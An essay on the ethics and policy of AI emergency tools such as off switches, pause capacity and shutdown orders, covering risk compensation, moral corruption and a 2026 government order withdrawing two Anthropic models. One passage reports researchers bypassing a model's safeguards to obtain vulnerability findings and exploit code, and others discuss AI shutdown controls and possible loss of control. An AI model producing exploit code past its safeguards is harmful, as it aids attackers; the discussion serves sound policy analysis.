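Safety measures might also increase expected harm without making anyone careless. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would therefore be wrong to give it to her.

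The equivalent argument against AI safety has four premises:

- A safety failure will happen. For AI, this means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures increase the power that AI is expected to have at its first failure, because they delay the failure while AI keeps improving.
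- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

A safety measure may do more harm than good even if failure is not certain. Suppose AI would kill 10,000 people in two years without the measure, or a million people in six years with it. If the measure had a 50 per cent chance of preventing the failure, the expected number of deaths would still be 500,000. It would need a 99 per cent chance of success to bring expected deaths down to 10,000.

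Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists deny that a failure is inevitable. For them to be right, safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, because a rarer failure comes later and does more damage. The paper names three obstacles. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, such as the person who writes a rule or the device that cuts the power ("bottlenecking"). Near-perfect safety requires fine control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage (the "perfection barrier"). Even if AI strengthens safety and danger equally, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one bad moment may be enough for a failure ("equilibrium fluctuation").

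Holists accept that safety makes the first failure worse but look at everything that follows. Some expect people to learn more from a serious failure, and others think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. A third group compares the situation to a terrorist who will attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it still saves the villagers. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people apply lessons slowly, that nobody can be confident the benefits will outweigh the harm, and that a catastrophe, unlike the attacks, isn't certain. They add that AI that seems safe may attract more investment and bring the catastrophe forward.

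Mitigators would limit the damage from a failure, as a net does for a falling climber. They face the same three obstacles, and repairing harm is often harder than preventing it. But the paper accepts that ordinary mitigation can be valuable if it doesn't encourage faster development. It also accepts that it might be a very good idea to fix handles to the rock, which would help the climber get higher and give her something to grab if she fell.

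### Is an off switch chalk or a safety net?

Shutdown infrastructure is meant to be a safety net, since an off switch doesn't make a model more capable. It could still fit the argument's third premise, because if operators stop every small incident, the first event that kills 10,000 people will come later, when AI is more powerful.

That would be a reason to leave out the off switch only if an early disaster would keep AI from becoming more powerful. A climber who falls has to start again, but AI developers still have their models after an accident and can continue from there. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then released a more capable model in September. Without an off switch, the likely result is an early disaster followed by a larger one.

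Cappelen and colleagues argue that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This assumes that each climb begins on the ground. A disaster with 10,000 deaths might provoke a much stronger response than the break-in did, and might even end the development of dangerous AI. But nobody could count on that response, and it would come only after 10,000 people had died.

The three obstacles are more persuasive as a warning against relying on the switch for long. An imperfect switch can pass the break-even test and provide time for prevention, but it is a poor substitute for prevention because each new crisis is another chance for it to fail. If it works 90 per cent of the time, the chance that it stops five independent crises in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and the chance that it stops ten is 35 per cent.

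Unlike chalk, which helps a climber go higher, pause capacity can stop the climb. The argument therefore supports pause capacity, if anything, and Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow. But a developer who is sure it can pause at any time may still go closer to the danger, so pause capacity doesn't remove the worry about how developers will behave.

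### Evidence from AI

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closest to a direct experiment on this question. The analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

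The player in front at the end won a prize, but could lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of losing them rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A winner who chose it in two-thirds of the rounds faced a 60 per cent risk if the maximum was 90 per cent, and a 40 per cent risk if it was 60.

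Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in unsafe choices between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a moderate reduction in risk wouldn't make developers much more reckless. But people often chose unsafe development even when they could lose everything, which is worrying. Unsafe choices appeared more common in the 10 per cent group, though that difference was not statistically significant from the second round onwards. A tool that seemed to remove most of the risk might therefore have a larger effect.

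Participants responded more clearly to their rivals. When players were level with their opponent and had just played safe, their odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This result comes from an unplanned analysis and does not prove cause and effect. If an off switch made one company speed up, others might follow even if they didn't trust the switch. But the experiment had no off switch, and its players risked only their own money, so it can't show how an AI company would respond to having an off switch.

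Some public statements mention a backup alongside going faster. According to Axios, President Trump has said of AI that "we always have something to stop them". In a post of 21 September, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he wrote that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to" but that he would "only encourage AI". In the same post he called the warnings a hoax and said that America must stay ahead of China, so he would probably encourage AI even without a backup. Mark Beall suggested more directly that an off switch permits more speed when he said that brakes let cars go fast, but he was promoting a bill rather than deciding whether to release a model.

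Release decisions are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI released Astra once it judged the safeguards sufficient, which is how its safety policy is supposed to work. This shows that safeguards can lead to a release, but not that the release made the world more dangerous or that an off switch was the deciding factor. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests another possible case, in which training models on human feedback made them more reliable and may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. The post doesn't measure this effect.

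Congress hasn't passed a shutdown law, so we can't yet observe how it behaves after passing one. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September the Senate blocked Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Outside Congress, confidence in shutdown doesn't always lead to complacency. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks AI systems can still be shut down and dismisses the debate about kill switches, but he wants compulsory monitoring. Brendan Steinhauser, whose group campaigns for AI safety, wants Congress to pass both the AI Kill Switch Act and a law on reporting incidents.

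None of this evidence shows a developer or government taking more risk because of an AI shutdown tool, but it doesn't rule out that they would. Companies rarely publish the reasons they considered before a release, and an executive who became less cautious because of an off switch might not notice the change or disclose it.

### Could the tools make people more careful?

Preparing for an emergency could also increase caution. In the geoengineering games, players contributed more to prevention when the backup was unreliable. A drill could have a similar effect on an AI company. Suppose executives think a shutdown would stop 75 per cent of crises, and a drill convinces them that it would stop only 50 per cent. To keep the risk of an unstopped crisis at 10 per cent, they would have to reduce q, the chance of a crisis, from 40 per cent to 20 per cent. A successful drill could make them less cautious,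 especially if its organisers chose an easy scenario.

Pause capacity could encourage caution in another way. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports "building the brakes" so that countries can slow down if they need to. In one of his examples, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the other does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and building it first may not be worth that risk.

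A reliable way to verify a pause would help each country believe that the other was holding back, but a shutdown tool could weaken restraint by making it seem less dangerous to rush. If both countries thought the tool halved every risk of extinction, rushing would seem to add only 20 percentage points to that risk (25 per cent instead of 5), and a government might decide that the prize was worth it. Carlsmith's numbers are hypothetical, and governments may not weigh risks this way.

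### Keeping the tools from encouraging risk

The most useful precaution is to publish how often the tools fail, as Anthropic did with its monitoring. METR also spent three weeks attacking the company's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, according to Axios. Publishing such results makes it harder for executives, customers or ministers to believe that s is 75 per cent when it is 50. Regulators would probably have to make companies do so.

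Near misses also matter, and airlines record them even when nobody is hurt. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes something similar for AI agents, whose reputation scores would fall whenever the software had to undo their mistakes. If the same rule applied to companies, a successful emergency stop would count as evidence that prevention had failed. But a penalty for every stop would give staff a reason not to use the emergency stop. It would be better to penalise the dangerous behaviour that led to the stop, and to increase the penalty if the company failed to act.

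Regulators could also refuse to let a company count an unproven tool in its favour. Gan examines proposals to limit the risk each company may create, for example to 1 per cent a month, or about 11 per cent over a year. Suppose a company's models would create a risk of 2 per cent a month without an off switch. If the company says the switch halves that risk, it appears to meet the limit. But if the switch stops only a quarter of crises, the risk is 1.5 per cent a month, or about 16 per cent over a year. Gan's rule for safety research is that regulators should rely only on the lowest productivity they can't rule out. The same rule would work for off switches, and it would give companies a reason to test them properly.

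Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for some of the danger they create. An insurer could charge more for a model released with little testing, or refuse cover until an independent audit had checked the off switch. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a mixed record in other industries. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, but others have underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. Insurance helps least with the worst disasters, because an insurer can't pay out more than it has.

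## Is preparing for an AI emergency a way of avoiding responsibility?

An emergency tool can serve as an excuse even if it changes nobody's behaviour. A company that would have raced ahead anyway may point to its off switch when critics ask what it is doing about the danger. Gardiner criticises excuses like this as moral corruption.

*Climate Change and Moral Corruption* (Di Paola, 2013) quotes Gardiner's fullest definition of moral corruption, which draws on Kant. Morally corrupt people look for reasons to doubt that a duty exists or is strict, until what remains of it suits their wishes. Gardiner's example is John Dashwood in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, who promises his dying father to look after his stepmother and half-sisters. Dashwood first plans to give the sisters £1,000 each. His wife talks him down to £500, then to a yearly allowance for their mother, then to occasional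 gifts of money, and finally to help with moving house and presents of fish and game. He has a reason for each reduction and never decides to break his promise.

### Why convenient arguments deserve suspicion

Three pressures tempt people to reason like Dashwood about climate change: its global spread, its effects over time and the weakness of moral theory. Gardiner thinks the worst pressure comes from the effects over time. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, he imagines generations that do not overlap. Nearly all of them would rather every generation limited its pollution than none did. But whichever generation is in charge gains from polluting and leaves most of the harm to its successors. Two countries in a similar position could make a deal and punish each other for breaking it, but later generations can't punish earlier ones or offer them anything in return.

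With AI, the global pressure is at least as strong, because a few companies in a few countries would earn most of the profit while everyone shared the danger. The theoretical pressure is strong too, because people can choose the risk estimate and the risk limit that suit them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Other experts give much lower figures, and there is no agreed limit on the risk a company may impose on strangers.

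The pressure from time is weaker if the danger is only a few years away, because the people creating it and most of those who would suffer from it are alive at the same time. They can bargain, sue, vote and retaliate, so a failure to agree is harder to excuse.

Gardiner lists eight ways people corrupt their own reasoning, including complacency, hypocrisy and unreasonable doubt. He spends the most time on selective attention, or dwelling on the parts of a problem that excuse inaction. For example, politicians can avoid discussing what they owe future people by talking only about how hard it is to get other countries to cut emissions.

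Talk of a race can have the same effect in AI. The race is real, but talking about it shifts attention from what the speaker should do to what rivals might do. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, notes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use superintelligence morally. At most one of them can be right, so most of them are wrong about a claim that justifies their business.

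A speaker's interests matter most when listeners have to take a claim on trust. Suppose a company would say that a rival was close behind 90 per cent of the time if that were true and 70 per cent of the time if it were false, because the claim gives it an excuse to move fast. A listener who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should then raise that only to 56 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.6). If an employee with nothing to gain would say the same thing 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false, the same listener should move from 50 to 86 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.7). A speaker's interests don't matter much when anyone can check the argument's premises.

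### The Survival Argument

Gardiner's Survival Argument is a parody in which a family trains to fight its way through a climate crisis that people could still prevent. Gardiner uses it to argue that plausible premises can still lead to the wrong course of action, because they cover only what to do if prevention fails and leave out what people should be doing to prevent the crisis. Gardiner suggests that the arm-the-future argument may share this flaw.

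The parody is persuasive partly because the preparation is so extreme. The parents take their children out of school and build a fortified camp, which leaves little time for anything else and protects nobody outside the family. Hardly anyone would accuse them of evading responsibility if they stored two weeks' food in the cellar, took a first-aid course and kept campaigning for cleaner energy, because preparation is objectionable only when it displaces a duty.

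The Survival Argument therefore counts against a company that moves its engineers from safety testing to shutdown drills, or a government that builds secure bunkers for its ministers without regulating AI developers, but not against a company that adds drills to its existing safety work. Unlike the family's camp, most AI emergency tools also protect strangers.

### What people owe when the emergency is their own fault

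Helping people prepare for an earthquake can be generous, but if you are causing the disaster, helping them prepare is only part of what you owe them. A landlord who knows that a building's wiring is dangerous might give each tenant a rope for climbing out of the window. The ropes may save lives, but the landlord should still fix the wiring.

Gardiner thinks the landlord owes the tenants something better than the rope, such as new wiring or another flat, and compensation if they have to jump and are injured. The landlord may also have to accept more of the danger, perhaps by moving into the top-floor flat until the repairs are done. In the climate case, Gardiner suggests that people today might owe future generations a large compensation fund or a worldwide programme for climate refugees. If the threat were extreme enough, people today might even have to try risky geoengineering on themselves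 to prevent it.

The landlord is even more culpable if they put off the repairs partly because the ropes were good. Gardiner thinks people who let a preventable crisis develop, partly because they know others will have a lesser evil available, are liable for punishment as well as compensation. A developer would be in this position if it released a dangerous model because it expected a government to shut the model down in time.

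AI developers could meet some of these duties. They could pay hospitals to keep enough staff to work without AI, and compensate customers for losses during a shutdown. They could also take on more of the risk by accepting unlimited legal liability, or by withholding most of their executives' pay for ten years and cancelling it if a serious accident happens in that time.

Compensation cannot cover the worst cases, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and nobody can compensate the dead. Executives can't bear the risk of extinction for other people either, since they would all die together. The larger the possible disaster, the more the duties of those who might cause it consist of preventing it.

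### Companies that warn of disaster and keep building

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation post, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves.

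The post supports the charge of moral corruption, but Coxon's other statements complicate it. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared it would come under pressure to do so. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake.

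Coxon seems to have had little to gain by speaking out. He left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) praised him for giving up his shares and thought this protected him from accusations of self-interest. He still has shares in OpenAI, but the slowdown he wants would probably make them less valuable. His sincerity is a good reason to believe his account of what he saw and heard, though it doesn't make his forecast correct.

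*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post in May 2024 by Jan Leike, who was leaving OpenAI. The size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that his claims are true. Lichtenberg notes that people may come to believe a claim simply because they keep seeing it.

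Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes colleagues who are terrified of what they are building but feel trapped. If their company stops, less conscientious people may take its place, but if it continues, the colleagues themselves may help cause enormous harm.

Dashwood's wife changes his view of what he ought to do. Other people still recognize the danger but lack the strength of character to act on it, and Di Paola, replying to Gardiner, thinks that Gardiner concentrates too much on the first problem. Benton's colleagues seem to differ from Dashwood in that they still believe in the danger. Some of them may lack resolve, and others may be right that leaving would make things worse.

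Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, admits he was once more like Dashwood. In a letter to researchers on 8 October, he wrote that he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody else would find a solution in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. He now urges people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, though he accepts that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

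The case for leaving depends on the job, because the departure of a pretraining researcher like Coxon may slow the development of dangerous models a little, while losing a safety researcher may make the models less safe. Bengio answers that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to release. This is plausible, but it is hard to see how models would become safer if everyone who worried about them left. An employee who stays for this reason may be right, although the same reason lets them keep a well-paid job.

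The companies' own calls for restraint can be read as taking responsibility or as avoiding it. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. In September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, and Bengio thought their speeches were very similar to his own. But in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race. He later wrote that the chief executives do not act like people who believe they have a choice.

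What a company gives up under its own proposal is better evidence of sincerity than how worried its leaders sound. Anthropic lost some time by delaying training, even if only a little. OpenAI would give up nothing under its proposed limits on superintelligence until its rivals agreed. The proposal may still be sincere, since a limit may only be worth having if everyone accepts it, but outsiders can't tell from the proposal whether it is.

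Bengio mentions a precedent from 1946, when the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control. Under the offer, known as the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused, and each side could blame the other for the arms race that followed.

### Governments, campaigners and people with no say

Di Paola objects that Gardiner's "we" covers too many people, from private individuals to the whole of humanity. Governments, for example, owe their first duty to citizens alive today, so they may be justified in putting present needs ahead of the distant future. This is a reasonable defence of a government that moves slowly on climate change, but it doesn't work for AI, because if the danger could arrive within ten years, a government that tolerates it for economic growth is failing citizens alive today.

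Governments can also use weak agreements to hide inaction. Gardiner describes countries that negotiate climate accords with little substance, announce them as great achievements, and carry on as before. The Seoul commitments came close to this, since many of the companies that signed did not publish the safety policies they had promised. A shutdown law could serve the same purpose if ministers cited it whenever anyone asked about testing. But this criticism would not apply to a government that also made testing compulsory.

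It is hard to accuse most outside campaigners of using emergency preparation to avoid responsibility. In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator. Their letter also asks for AI security breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Benton wants companies to report near misses as well as accidents, and to submit to independent checks against minimum standards. These demands aim at prevention, and meeting them would immediately cost the companies money and limit their freedom.

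Campaigners have interests too. Bengio's letter is partly a recruitment appeal for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Benton, who wants companies to let outsiders assess AI risks, was about to join METR, which does that kind of assessment. These interests are modest and public, and neither campaigner gains anything if companies put off safety work. Still, they are a reason to check Bengio's claims about LawZero's prospects as carefully as Anthropic's claims about its own.

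Some people have no say at all. A nurse in Kenya has no vote in American elections and no influence over OpenAI, and may never learn how close an accident came. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. If the nurse argues for an international off switch, nobody could reasonably call this an evasion of responsibility, because the nurse didn't create the danger and is among the people who are owed better protection. The same argument may still be an excuse when a chief executive makes it.

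Gardiner holds that when governments fail at a task citizens have delegated to them, responsibility falls back on the citizens. Di Paola asks why citizens had that responsibility in the first place, since a single person can make almost no difference to the climate. The question is even harder to answer for AI, because most people have less influence over the danger than over their own emissions. American voters can at least press Congress to act, but people elsewhere can do little more than press their own governments to negotiate.

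### Can a suspect argument still be right?

A bad motive doesn't make a conclusion false. A tobacco company that recommended seat belts to distract people from lung cancer would still be right about seat belts. Betz (2011), in *The case for climate engineering research*, therefore sets out the factual and moral assumptions of the arm-the-future argument and asks which objections undermine them. The charge of moral corruption doesn't undermine the assumptions, but it is a reason to examine them more carefully and to doubt that someone who accepts the conclusion has done everything duty requires.

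In *Picking Our Poison*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman (2022) defends a limited version of the lesser-evil argument. Freiman argues that if people really are forced to choose between a climate catastrophe and less harmful geoengineering, they ought to choose geoengineering. The people preparing it need not have failed morally, Freiman adds. They may be campaigning for better measures while foreseeing that they will not persuade enough people, in which case working on a backup seems blameless. Many advocates of AI emergency tools are in this position, including Coxon, who wants the companies to agree to slow down and thinks a temporary ban on more capable models may be needed.

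Freiman's defence is compatible with much of what Gardiner says about responsibility, because it concerns what to do once the choice is forced, while Gardiner's claim about duties concerns what people owe for forcing it. Freiman cites an example from the philosopher Eric Mack that involves both. A hiker who would otherwise freeze to death may break into an empty cabin, but must compensate the owner afterwards. Similarly, an official may be right to shut down an AI system that a hospital depends on, but someone would still owe the hospital compensation, preferably the company whose model caused the emergency.

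Gardiner also worries that choosing geoengineering would leave a moral stain, because it would reveal how far people were prepared to go to avoid cutting emissions. Preston (2011), in *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable*, replies that the stain is already there because people have failed to cut emissions. Geoengineering might even be a serious attempt to make amends. Similarly, an AI company that has done dangerous work can make amends by building a good off switch, provided it doesn't treat the switch as permission to continue that work.

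Gardiner suggests that in some situations every available option might be wrong. If that were true, moral theory could not guide the official at the data centre, who urgently needs guidance. It seems better to say that the official may cut the power and should regret having had to. Philosophers call this agent-regret, which people feel about something they did even if they were right to do it. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of their own will normally feel it, and we would think less of a driver who didn't. This view lets people admit that something has gone badly wrong and still act.

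Gardiner has another argument that is harder to answer. He asks how strongly a duty to prepare the lesser evil can bind people who are refusing every better option. It is odd for a company to feel obliged to build an off switch but not to slow down. But breaking a greater duty doesn't cancel a lesser one. A drunk driver should still brake for a pedestrian, though braking doesn't excuse driving drunk. Likewise, building an off switch doesn't excuse a company's recklessness.

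### Three signs of an excuse

Di Paola points out that if moral corruption works by changing people's judgement, they can't rely on that judgement to notice it. Outsiders need signs they can check without knowing what anyone is thinking. Three useful signs are that the tool requires nothing from its proposer now, replaces a stricter duty, and moves the burden to other people. The table applies these signs to one example of each kind of emergency tool.

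| Sign | Shutdown: the AI Kill Switch Act | Pause: the July letter on pacing AI | Promise: Anthropic's policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs its proposer nothing now | Yes, for its sponsors | Almost nothing | Very little |
| Replaces a stricter duty | Not so far | Not by itself | Yes |
| Moves the burden to others | Partly, to customers | Partly, to governments | Yes, if a careless rival is close |

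The first sign is weak evidence on its own, because some good ideas cost little. The AI Kill Switch Act would cost its sponsors nothing, and covered companies can already switch off models they run themselves. It doesn't replace a stricter law, and one of its sponsors has also proposed compulsory incident reports. Its main fault is that it doesn't require anyone to maintain a backup, so a hospital might have to pay for a shutdown it did nothing to cause. Congress could fix this by making the developer pay.

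Whether signing the July letter looks like avoiding responsibility depends on the signer's power. A junior engineer can't pause a company, so asking the government for the means to do it may be the most useful thing the engineer can do. A co-founder has more power, and signing a letter is much easier than using that power. The co-founder could reply that one company's pause would achieve little and that agreements between competitors might break antitrust law, which Benton also considers a real obstacle. That is a good reason to ask for help, but it doesn't explain why a co-founder would wait for the government before supporting measures a company can take alone, such as letting outsiders investigate its near misses.

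The signs are clearest in Anthropic's policy. The company has replaced its promise to pause with promises that depend on its competitors. If it continues because a careless rival is close behind, people outside both companies share the added risk. Di Paola contrasts arrangements like this with a resolve, an intention people adopt to hold firm against temptation whatever others do, and the old promise was closer to a resolve.

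The comparison with Dashwood is also closer in the AI case than in the climate case. Di Paola objects that Dashwood had made a promise, whereas nobody has promised future generations to cut emissions. Anthropic did make a promise, and then found reasons to replace it with a weaker one.

Those reasons may still be good. If a careful company's pause would only hand the lead to a reckless one, keeping the old promise could do more harm than breaking it. Anthropic could make its reasons easier to believe by accepting a restriction that doesn't depend on its rivals. For example, it could let an outside body decide whether a rival is close enough to justify continuing, and agree to pause whenever the answer is no.

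## Does preparing for an AI emergency make one more likely to be declared?

Even a government that works hard on prevention, and never uses its emergency tools as an excuse, might use them too soon. The presumed-emergency objection concerns this danger and combines three claims. Planning may narrow people's attention to one imagined crisis. An organisation set up to handle a crisis may look for occasions to act. And calling something an emergency may free officials from their usual limits.

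Each claim can be true without the others. Officials who do not want to expand their office may still plan for the wrong crisis, and a president may declare an emergency that nobody planned for.

### The objection in climate policy

Holly Jean Buck's book *After Geoengineering* imagines a "desperation point" at which society gives up on emission cuts alone and decides to try something else. *Getting geoengineering back-to-front*, a critical review in The Ecologist, denies that there will be such a moment. For island nations losing land to the sea it has already passed, while people on high ground in rich countries may not reach it for decades. The review also doubts that "we" would make the decision, because states and large companies hold the power. It argues that planning for the desperation point distracts from the political choice people face now between geoengineering and emission cuts.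 The review is openly socialist, but one can reject its politics and still accept that a slow crisis has no obvious starting point, so somebody has to choose when to call it an emergency.

Gardiner suggests that the best time to stop a large project may be before anyone has spent the money or created the institutions, because large projects gain institutional momentum. An agency with aircraft, pilots and a sulphate budget would have an incentive to treat a hot summer as a reason to start spraying. Momentum isn't inevitable, as Britain's lapsed geoengineering projects show, but those were small grants with no permanent agency behind them.

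People can claim an emergency to escape the usual moral rules, so Gardiner recommends wariness towards such claims rather than disbelief. Real emergencies sometimes justify exceptions, but unless somebody checks the claim, people can get the same exemption with a false one.

Claims of an emergency are harder to check for AI than for the climate. Anyone can measure temperature, but the evidence of an AI emergency may exist only in one company's logs or in a confidential test report. An AI emergency may have a clearer beginning, however, since an agent either is or isn't inside a hospital's servers.

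### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw frontier models at short notice. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations that defend computer systems.

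At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

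Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He did not explain why that risk made the restrictions necessary. The order applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

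The immediate cause was a report from Amazon. Its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor, known flaws. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, so its results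 don't settle the dispute, but anyone with access to the models and the Amazon report could have repeated the tests within days.

### Was the order legal?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, an online law journal. The letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need.

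The letter relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law novel. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the position that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

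Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies another mismatch between the order, which covered foreign nationals from every country, and the military-intelligence provision, which concerns a defined set of countries. Fable's users also receive only its answers, not its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on thousands of those answers, a method called distillation. But the essay notes that export rules already exempt a program's machine-readable form from the restriction on sharing technology with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original code.

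An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. The two sides reached an agreement before the court could decide much. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos again. He lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and the models returned the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing and research. The effects reached other companies too. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

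### Power without prepared rules

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, criticises the order as a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". He thinks the legal basis was at least plausible, but objects that nobody had decided beforehand how dangerous a model must be before the government may withdraw it. He wants Congress to set standards and a process.

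On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing standards, which a company needs to know on the first day of a shutdown order. In their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), they asked whether other public models had the same ability, what evidence would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the law requires for emerging technology.

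The lack of a standard also made it hard to rule out that the government issued the export order because of a grudge against Anthropic. The company was already in court over a Pentagon decision to blacklist it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar orders against models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials may still have acted in good faith on an alarming report. With a published standard, outsiders could have compared Fable with its rivals and judged for themselves.

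The case is evidence against a simple form of the presumed-emergency objection. Congress had passed no kill-switch law, and no agency had a procedure for withdrawing an AI model, yet the government withdrew two within hours by adapting a tool it already had for controlling exports.

This is a looser kind of momentum than Gardiner describes. An existing department, rather than a new AI agency looking for work, treated access to a model as an export because it can control exports. The choice of tool then narrowed officials' attention. If Fable's safeguards were weak, an American criminal could get around them as easily as a foreign spy, but the order as written left Americans free to use the model. Rozenshtein points out that the order also barred some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem.

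The speed of the order is easier to defend. If Sacks was right about the danger, waiting for public consultation would have given attackers weeks to use the bypass. But the government lacked a procedure for the days that followed, with a deadline, an agreed test and somebody neutral to run it.

### Who may order a shutdown, and of what?

In October, Klaassen and Frazier asked the same questions about the kill switches that lawmakers want (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026). They think it is still dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified.

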